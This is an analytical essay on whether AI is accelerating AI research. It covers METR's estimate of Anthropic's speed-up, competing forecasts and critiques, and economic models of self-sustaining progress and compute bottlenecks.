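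A 12-fold gain in researchers' productivity and a doubling of the pace of progress could both be real if each doubling of output raised the pace by 21 per cent. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people. It can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though staff described "signs of life".

METR lists reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because AECI measures tasks with checkable answers, on which models may improve faster than on other work, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. It could be too low because some growth rates seemed to have risen further very recently, and because AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful new models are in practice.

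Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides compute between improving capabilities and safety. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that an account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

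The redactions matter more because Anthropic's earlier public statement was less alarming than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

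A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of this kind. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July, though it agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low. Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

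OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change in pace. By October, its researchers were running 11 times as much agent work as in May, equivalent to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher every day. Yet on the company's own version of the ECI, its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17 per cent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the frontier since late 2024. The comparison is loose, because the two figures come from different versions of the index and most of the growth in agent use is too recent to have affected finished models. It does show that the use of AI can grow much faster than measured progress.

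### What forecasters infer

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid automation. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress substantially. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2029. They now see a chance of between 35 and 65 per cent that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research.

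Others get similar dates by extending recent trends. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, who projected from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might carry out nearly all of it by the end of that year. Claude's share had risen from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months. But the remaining work may be harder to automate than the work Claude took over first, and the six-month rise doesn't show whether it is.

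Forecasts by experts outside these groups vary more. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* draws on interviews with 25 researchers at companies and universities, held in August and September 2025, just before the acceleration that METR measured. Most expected agents to progress from assistants to autonomous AI developers, but they disagreed about what would follow, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Some well-informed people have since proved too cautious. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, as Mowshowitz recounts.

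Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the most detailed objection. Forecasters often extrapolate the length of the benchmark tasks that models can complete. Among the models in METR's benchmark sample, the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time doubles with about every five ECI points. At 15 points a year, that length would grow about 8-fold annually, and at 29 points, more than 50-fold. If the index rose twice as fast, AI could therefore finish a month of research unaided much sooner.

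Naam argues that work inside AI companies does not show this. He calculates from data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates of task length based on ECI scores are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and the original *AI 2027* scenario is off by a factor of more than 100. He says the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

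Much of this depends on the 80 per cent standard. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check, if we treat the two groups of tasks as typically three and six hours long and assume that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the length doubles:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on three-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on six-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
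| Implied length at 50% success | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Implied length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The task length at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time was close to Naam's 16 minutes in October, barely longer than in March, while the length at which they succeed half the time had more than doubled. The same data produce both results because success on long tasks rose faster than success on short ones probably did. The 80 per cent figures are much less certain than the 50 per cent figures because they require extrapolating well beyond the task lengths that OpenAI reported. Agents seem to fail many short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as unclear instructions or the kind of work involved.

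The relevant standard of reliability depends on how people use the agents. An agent that succeeds half the time can save a researcher a lot of work if its failures do little harm and are easy to notice. This may be how AI can speed up Anthropic's research without being reliable enough to do it alone. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 requires more reliable agents, since an AI system that replaces the best researchers must also work without their corrections.

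Naam also disputes that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. He thinks much of it came from catching up with competitors, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Their finding need not contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute, because staff, data and compute for experiments could all have grown faster. If they did, some of the speed-up will last only as long as Anthropic can keep increasing its spending, whereas a speed-up from AI might sustain itself if each better model helps enough in building the next.

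## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

If an AI system's first improvement raises its score by 10 points and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the gains can never total more than 20 points. If each round adds nine tenths as much as the last, the limit is 100. But if the gains are 10 points, then half of 10, then a third of 10, and so on, the total eventually passes any number, though it takes over 12,000 rounds to reach 100. Premise 4, that each gain helps the next enough to keep progress from dying out, is therefore a claim about how the gains change from round to round, and a few early successes can't establish it.

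### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that AI more intelligent than any person would lead within decades to AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate choice prevented it. This step relies on his proportionality thesis, which holds that the ability to design intelligent systems always rises in proportion to intelligence. If each machine can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent, fifty rounds multiply intelligence by 117.

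The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that an endless series of increases can approach a limit if each is much smaller than the last. Chalmers replied that his argument excludes such series by definition, because it requires every step to exceed a fixed minimum. This answers the formal objection but does not explain why steps of that size should keep coming. Chalmers had acknowledged that the thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish. If a 10 per cent gain led to one of 5 per cent, then one of 2.5 per cent, and so on, no later machine would be more than about 21 per cent better than the one that started the process.

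Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that there is very little evidence for the thesis. Chalmers compared Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. A fairly small difference in ability seemed to produce a large difference in results. But the example comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it can't show that returns stay high over many rounds. It doesn't include a second round, because Turing's computers designed nothing. It also doesn't separate intelligence from skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

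These criticisms are fair. The Darwin Gödel Machine provides better evidence because its improved agents were also better at improving agents. But it ran for only 80 cycles and never changed the underlying model.

Thorstad also argues that the thesis is probably false over the long run, because research is like fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first and each later one takes longer. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. He says replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than the researchers.

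He also objects that intelligence grows much more slowly than the machinery behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study by Thompson and colleagues in which exponential growth in compute brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks.

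Ord points out that the chess and Go results depend on the scale used to measure progress. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in rating, while its odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by ten each time. Thorstad invited defenders of the thesis to propose a measure that grows exponentially, and the length of tasks that models can complete is now such a measure. However, he also asked why growth on such a measure should bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design AI, and the growth in task length doesn't explain why it would.

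### The record of chip design

Computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades, so chips are a long-running example of a technology contributing to its own improvement. According to Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Thorstad reports a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) that the industry kept up this pace from 1971 to 2014 only because research effort rose about 18-fold. Each doubling took more work, even though the engineers' computers and design software kept improving.

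This finding undermines an argument in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom modelled the rate of improvement as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. He supposed that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, as Moore's law and better software might suggest, which would mean that recalcitrance falls as machines improve. Once AI supplied most of the effort, its capability would double in 7.5 months and become infinite within 18 months. Thorstad objects that effort was not constant, so the record shows recalcitrance rising.

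Hanson and Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons from cases like this, first in 1998 and then in a 2008 debate on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson argued that people have always used tools to make better tools, and that this has produced fairly steady growth across the economy without any one project getting far ahead of the others. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart's team deliberately used its own tools to build better ones, which he called bootstrapping, but it never got far ahead of the rest of the industry.

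Yudkowsky replied that such loops did not improve the most important part, the researchers' brains. Better tools saved time on some of the work, but the same brains did the rest. If the researchers themselves had run on the chips, each new generation of chips would have made them faster, and steady growth would have become explosive.

Bloom and colleagues' figure allows a rough test of that claim. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. If the effort per doubling rose 18-fold over that period, each doubling took about 14 per cent more work than the last. Now suppose that programs running on the chips do all the research, and that twice as many transistors let them do twice as much work. The next doubling needs 1.14 times the work but has twice the workforce, so it takes only 57 per cent as long. If the first takes two years, the total is

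2 + 1.14 + 0.65 + … ≈ 4.7 years,

after which the number of transistors would be infinite.

The record is consistent with both views. As Hanson said, better computers did not accelerate progress while people did most of the research. But the research got harder much more slowly than the chips got more powerful, so researchers running on those chips could have outpaced the difficulty. The calculation is unrealistic because it leaves out factories and equipment, which don't become twice as fast when chips do, and because transistors can't shrink forever. Still, it illustrates a possibility that is missing from Thorstad's fishing argument, which is that progress can accelerate even as discoveries become harder to make, provided that researchers improve faster than the difficulty grows.

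### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues turned this comparison into a general condition. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when developers need less training compute to reach a given capability. The percentage growth rate of A is the flow of new improvements divided by A. If A rises by 1 per cent, the growth rate therefore increases only if the flow of improvements rises by more than 1 per cent. With staff and compute held constant, three quantities matter:

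- d is the direct effect of existing algorithms on discovery. If A rises by 1 per cent and AI capability stays the same, the flow of improvements changes by d per cent.
- c is the percentage gain in AI capability from a 1 per cent rise in A.
- b is the percentage gain in the flow of improvements from a 1 per cent rise in capability.

Economists call such quantities elasticities. A 1 per cent rise in A changes the flow by d per cent directly and by b × c per cent through more capable AI, so progress accelerates if

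d + b × c > 1.

If the sum is exactly one, growth is exponential at a steady rate. If it is less than one, growth slows.

Chips illustrate the direct effect. Transistor counts grew about five times as fast as research effort, so keeping growth steady took about 0.19 per cent more effort for every 1 per cent rise in the count. If improvements are proportional to effort, d was about 0.81. That is less than 1, so growth would have slowed if the number of researchers had stayed constant. If the researchers had themselves been running on the chips, that would have added 1, for a total of 1.81.

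For AI, b is hard to measure, so the researchers split it into two steps. Let e be the percentage gain in total research effort from 1 per cent more capability, and λ the percentage gain in the flow of improvements from 1 per cent more effort. Then b = λ × e. If d is less than one, subtracting it from both sides and dividing by 1 − d turns the condition into

λ/(1 − d) × e × c > 1.

The fraction is the return to research. When progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Researchers can estimate both rates.

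Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, which makes the return to research 1. They put c at 6.5, their slope for the ECI against the logarithm of compute. Because they define capability as e^ECI, e is the gain in research effort from one extra ECI point. The condition becomes

1 × e × 6.5 > 1, or e > 0.15.

Each extra ECI point would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, for example, so Anthropic would have to get about 15 per cent more research done just by switching to it.

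The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold speed-up. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is

4^(1/16) = 1.09,

or 9 per cent per point. Meeting the condition would have required a speed-up of roughly tenfold. On these figures, the left side of the condition is about 0.56, so the loop strengthens progress but can't yet make it accelerate without growth in staff or compute.

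### Why the verdict is uncertain

The weakest input is the effect of capability on research. The fourfold figure comes from a survey, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also measures people's work, which is only part of research effort. One estimate they cite puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training models. If staff also account for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in their work multiplies total effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which is a gain of 3 per cent per ECI point.

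But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If the first eight points brought no speed-up and the last eight brought all of it, the recent gain would be 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. Newer answers from Anthropic's staff suggest a lower figure. Their estimate of the speed-up doubled within a few months, from about 6-fold to 12-fold. If the company's models gained 7 to 10 points in that time, as their recent trend implies for three or four months, the speed-up grew by between 7 and 10 per cent per point.

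Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate e from spending:

e = γ × (share of research spending that goes on running AI agents).

Here γ measures how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Estimates of 0.15 to 0.3, based on work from 2023, imply that one ECI point is worth the same as having 16 to 35 per cent more agents. At 0.3, a company would reach the threshold only if it spent more than half its research budget on running agents. At 0.15, even the entire budget would fall slightly short. AI companies don't publish this share, but it is probably rising fast. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

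The other inputs are better measured, but plausible changes to them also move the threshold a long way.

| Assumption | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| Original estimates | 15% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 7% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 18% |
| Research effort grows 5-fold a year | 23% |
| Ten times the compute adds 9 to 11 ECI points, not 15 | 21–26% |

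A 10-fold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency would reverse the conclusion, because the threshold would fall below 9 per cent. The 10-fold figure is a 2026 estimate that covers the whole training process, while the 2.5-fold figure covers only pretraining in the largest runs. The 5-fold growth in effort is hypothetical, but the rapid spread of agents makes growth above threefold plausible. The last row uses the comparison of LLaMA models that had the same algorithms and data.

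Companies could settle much of this by publishing how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and agents. More directly, they could give a new model to some teams, chosen at random, and its predecessor to the rest, then compare how much research each group completes. This would measure the benefit of the extra capability, which surveys about working with and without AI don't isolate.

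### If AI did all the research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached a more favourable conclusion in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked what would happen if AI could do every part of AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. Their toy model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

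If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the one after takes 18, progress slows, because two researchers need three months for the first and four need four and a half months for the second. If the doublings instead take 3 papers and then 4.5, they last 1.5 months and then just over one. Research becomes harder in both cases, but in the second the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The waits, including the one before these two, then add up to eight months, at which point efficiency becomes infinite in the model.

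Forethought summarises this contest as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. Progress accelerates if the number is above one. The central estimates ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. The estimate for image recognition, which Eth and Davidson considered more relevant to advanced AI, was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for improvements that these studies missed, such as better ways of using a trained model and entirely new abilities, they arrived at a best guess of 1 to 4. An earlier report by Davidson put the number at about 7 for computer hardware and about 5 for AI chips.

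But researchers made the past software gains while their hardware supply was growing. Some algorithms work well only on larger machines, so each increase in compute may have made new discoveries easy. For the case where hardware is fixed, Eth and Davidson lowered their estimate to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both slowing and accelerating progress. Much of the estimate rests on judgement, because nobody has measured how much the missing improvements would raise it or how much fixed hardware would lower it.

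The two analyses disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Forethought's number is essentially the return to research, which Cunningham and colleagues put at 1, in the middle of the range from 0.5 to 2. The analyses differ mainly in how much of the research AI does. If AI does all of it, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the research workforce, so e × c equals 1 even if the AI becomes no more intelligent. Today e × c is about 0.56, so progress would accelerate only if the return to research exceeded 1.8. Full automation would lower that threshold to 1, which is almost exactly the current estimate, so we can't tell from this evidence whether full automation would start a self-sustaining acceleration.

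Even if each improvement did not make the next one easier, progress could be very fast for a while. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes a month and the return to research is only 0.7. Each doubling would then take 35 per cent longer than the last, but software efficiency would still rise about 30-fold in the first year. With a return of 3, each doubling would take 63 per cent as long as the last, so the fifth would take less than five days.

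### How an acceleration could end

A return above one today may not stay there. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960 projected that if this accelerating growth continued, the population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations has projected a peak of about 11 billion.

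AI progress could also slow, as in Amdahl's law, because AI helps with only some of the improvements needed. Cunningham and colleagues add that some improvements soon reach a limit. If a program already runs a chip at half its maximum speed, better code can at most double the program's speed. Progress would then come in spurts unless AI also learned to help with the other improvements.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar condition that includes losses on the way from an idea to a working successor. Like the reproduction number of an epidemic, it measures whether each gain leads to a larger or smaller one:

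R = χ × a ÷ σ.

Here, *a* is how much a gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and makes it into the next system, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. Suppose a gain could raise productivity by 12 per cent, half the benefit survives and research becomes 8 per cent harder. Then R is 0.75, and the effect fades from one cycle to the next. If three quarters of the benefit survived, R would be 1.125 and the effect would grow, even though the model's ability had not changed.

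In this model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing R, so fast progress doesn't prove that the loop is self-sustaining. For example, the doubling in pace that METR measured at Anthropic doesn't show that R is above one there. R could also pass one before anyone noticed, because the effect grows slowly at first.

Companies can cross the threshold together even if none would do so alone. Suppose a gain at either of two similar companies leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at the same company and, through published research or shared tools, 0.4 times as large at the other. If both improve by one unit, each gains 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units in the next round. Estimates based on a single company could miss this effect.

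Burtsev shows that if research within one approach to AI has a limit, R falls below one as research nears that limit. A new approach could raise the limit and start another period of acceleration. Forethought also expects the return to research to fall to zero at the physical limits of a given amount of hardware, but sees no reason to think those limits are just above human ability. Humans are the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and may be far from the best possible design.

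### Cycle time and infinite growth

Passing the threshold would make growth accelerate, but it would not be enough to make growth infinite. Many economic models suggest otherwise because they treat improvement as continuous. Suppose a system's rate of improvement equals the square of its capability. In a continuous model that starts at 1, capability becomes infinite after one unit of time. Ord argues that AI systems improve in steps, because designing and training a successor takes time. If each generation adds the square of its capability to the next, the sequence is

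1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, …

This growth is extremely fast, but capability is still finite in every generation. It could become infinite by a given date only if generation times shrank towards zero fast enough, according to Ord's theorem on generation times. Any minimum generation time, even an hour, rules that out.

The shortest improvement cycles don't easily solve this problem. A system can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Better pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology could take decades.

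Forethought replies that developers could use part of each improvement to speed up training. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, developers could cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. Repeating this would make each cycle shorter than the last. Ord expects cycle time to reach a minimum, which seems more plausible than training time falling to zero. But the minimum could be far below today's cycle time, so progress could accelerate for a long time before reaching it.

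After that period, growth would depend on how much each cycle added. If each one multiplied capability by the same factor, growth would settle into a steady exponential, much faster than when people did the research, and would later level off as improvements ran out. Capability could stay finite at every date even if its growth rate kept rising, as it would if it grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on.

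This also limits what the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues can predict, because it measures the strength of the loop at current capabilities, and the outcome also depends on its strength at every later level. Ord treats a measurement above the threshold as evidence for an explosion and one below it as evidence against, but neither as proof. He also recommends that governments consider requiring leading companies to report how long their development cycles take.

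Progress can even look infinite because of the chosen measure. As a system approaches perfect reliability, the average time it works before making a mistake grows toward infinity, which would look like an explosion on a graph, while its percentage of correct answers would only rise to 100. The length of tasks that models can complete has a similar weakness, since a model could complete benchmark tasks of any length without fail and still lack creativity or the ability to learn efficiently.

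An explosion in the strict sense is therefore unlikely, but progress could still be too fast to manage. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stopped growing, each year would still bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade.

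## Limits from computing power and time

AI systems that did ten times as much thinking as today's researchers might not make research ten times as fast, because they would also need chips to test their ideas, and the tests would take time. If chips or time ran short, premise 5 would be false, and the loop between better AI and better research could weaken just as AI took over the thinking.

### What laboratories do with their chips

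Theory rarely predicts whether a change to a training method will help, so researchers train one model with the change and one without it, then compare the two. This takes little compute with small models, but a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains that most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments partly because researchers have to check that their algorithms still work at larger scale.

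Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of this paid for the final training runs that produced its released models. The rest went to experiments of various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and other work. Two smaller Chinese companies disclosed similar figures when they went public. Final runs took about 23 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million in R&D compute spending and 12 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million.

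These shares measure spending rather than calculation. Chips stand idle more often during experiments, because runs fail and researchers need time to find out why, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the calculation than of the spending. Much of the spending also goes toward learning what works, which a company behind the leaders may be able to do more cheaply. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation, since Anthropic reported that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai also trails the leaders, and its share is close to OpenAI's.

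Automated researchers use chips that could otherwise run experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* concludes that a company should run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are only as good as those of its best people. This conclusion is too strong, because an agent can help without having better ideas. It may save far more compute than it uses by finding a bug before a large run starts or by stopping a run that is clearly failing. OpenAI evidently thinks its agents are worth the chips, since it has sharply raised their share of research compute.

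So far, companies have also been able to buy more chips. OpenAI's research compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. For 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds, roughly triple the year before. Compute would become a much tighter limit if the amount of thinking grew a thousandfold while the number of chips grew threefold.

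### Substitutes and complements

How tight the limit would be depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. A baker can replace butter with margarine, but extra dough is no help once the oven is full. Economists often describe the whole range with one formula:

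Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Applied to AI research, the symbols have the following meanings:

- Y is the pace of progress.
- K is the compute available for research.
- L is the amount of thinking, by people and AI systems together.
- α is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1.
- ρ describes how well one input replaces the other. At 1 they are perfect substitutes, and the further ρ falls below 0, the more strongly they are complements.

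All quantities are measured relative to today's values, so K, L and Y start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), is the percentage by which a company minimising its costs changes its mix of inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. The formula is called the constant-elasticity formula because it keeps this number constant.

Suppose compute and thinking have equal weight, compute stays fixed and ρ is −0.2. Then

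Y = [0.5 + 0.5 × L^(−0.2)]^(−5).

As L grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, and Y approaches 0.5^(−5) = 2⁵ = 32. Even an unlimited number of perfect researchers could not make progress more than 32 times as fast as today. The ceiling of "about 30" in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) comes from this calculation.

Other values of ρ give very different ceilings. The table shows the pace of progress relative to today, with equal weights and fixed compute.

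| Amount of thinking | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 | 24 | 109 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | No ceiling |

A 32-fold ceiling on research effort would still allow a year's progress in eleven days at first. But if ideas become harder to find once effort has reached that ceiling, progress will slow again.

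The ceiling depends just as heavily on α, the weight given to compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that compute accounts for about two thirds of a leading company's research spending. If α is two thirds and ρ is −0.2, the ceiling falls from 32 to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. If α is one third with the same ρ, the ceiling rises to 243.

Limited compute can weaken the loop even if it sets no ceiling. At ρ = 0 and a weight of two thirds on compute, a thousand times as much thinking makes research effort only ten times as great. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this cuts the effective return to research to a third. All their estimates of the return then fall below one, the threshold for fully automated research on fixed chips to accelerate.

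### Estimates from AI companies

Economists' estimates of ρ in other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. One study of American manufacturing found an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about six. But estimates from manufacturing may be a poor guide to laboratories that train neural networks.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore looked for evidence from AI companies. They collected 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each one, they estimated staff numbers, average pay, the price of computing and the amount of research compute.

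The method relies on how companies respond to prices. Suppose the price of chips halves relative to researchers' wages. If compute and thinking are complements, a company buys less than twice as much compute per researcher, so compute's share of its budget falls. If they are substitutes, it buys more than twice as much, and compute's share rises.

Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of the formula. The simple version uses the raw amount of research compute and gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that a company would buy about six times as much compute per researcher if the relative price of chips halved. Compute and thinking would then be strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop an intelligence explosion.

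The other version counts the experiments a company can afford to run at nearly the size of the largest training runs. Computing became much cheaper, but the largest runs grew faster than prices fell, so each such experiment became more expensive relative to pay. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they couldn't do without these experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

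So the two versions give opposite answers. Whitfill and Wu show that when the elasticity is below one and compute is fixed, algorithms can improve explosively only if each improvement makes the next so much easier that human researchers alone would already cause an explosion. They find that condition implausible.

There is some reason to prefer the version with large experiments. If the simple version were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but doing so reversed it. However, both versions could be wrong, and the data behind them are weak. Nobody had figures for research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third of training compute in every company and every year, a ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. The data therefore contain no example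 of a company that had to work with fewer, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

They repeated the analysis with only DeepMind, with only recent years, and with other ways of estimating costs, and describe the results as qualitatively similar. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the simple version gave an elasticity of 0.89, just on the side of complements. Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

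### Forethought's objections

Forethought argues that estimates from other industries make compute look like a tighter limit on AI research than it is. One of its objections is that the ratio of labour to capital in the underlying data often varies by only a factor of two, whereas automation could multiply the amount of thinking by thousands or millions. Over such a narrow range, the formula gives almost the same results with or without a ceiling on progress. With equal weights, doubling the amount of thinking speeds up progress by 41 per cent if ρ is 0, which gives no ceiling, and by 40 per cent if ρ is −0.2, which does give one.

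Estimates of ρ also tend to be closer to zero over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that people gradually invent methods that make better use of whatever input is plentiful. Forethought thinks AI systems could reorganise research in this way within days or weeks. That is less certain, because finding better research methods is itself a research problem and may require experiments.

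The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of more intelligent or faster ones. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best. If that guess is right, equal weights and a ρ of −0.4 can't describe AI research, because they would limit the speedup to 5.7. But eight guesses about a situation nobody has observed are weak evidence. Forethought's view that a ceiling below 10 is implausible has a similar weakness, since it rests on conversations with researchers about what abundant thinking could achieve, such as designing better experiments, stopping bad ones early and making every part of the software more efficient.

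Forethought's most important reply to Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version is that research needs experiments rather than compute itself, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a model of a given ability takes half as much compute to train, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on it. The amount of thinking and the number of experiments would then both grow, and neither would limit the other.

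This works only if experiments on models of a fixed ability remain useful. Companies tend to use better algorithms to train more capable models, not to train equally capable ones with less computing power, and the number of experiments they can run at the new frontier doesn't rise. Forethought answers that algorithms did not improve more slowly over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. Recent growth rates support the claim that the number of possible experiments has fallen. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, the number of such runs that all the chips could perform falls by about a third each year.

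The second half is harder to interpret because a company can keep up its large experiments by spending more, even as the world total falls. OpenAI's spending in 2024 would have paid for about nine times as much experimental work as its final runs, so large experiments may not have been scarce enough there to slow progress.

Forethought also points out that the formula treats research as held back by its most constrained part. In practice, researchers need only one route to better AI that isn't limited by compute, such as extrapolating from small experiments or improving the tools around a model. This is a good argument against assuming a hard limit, but each route could still run out of improvements, as agents working on small programs often do.

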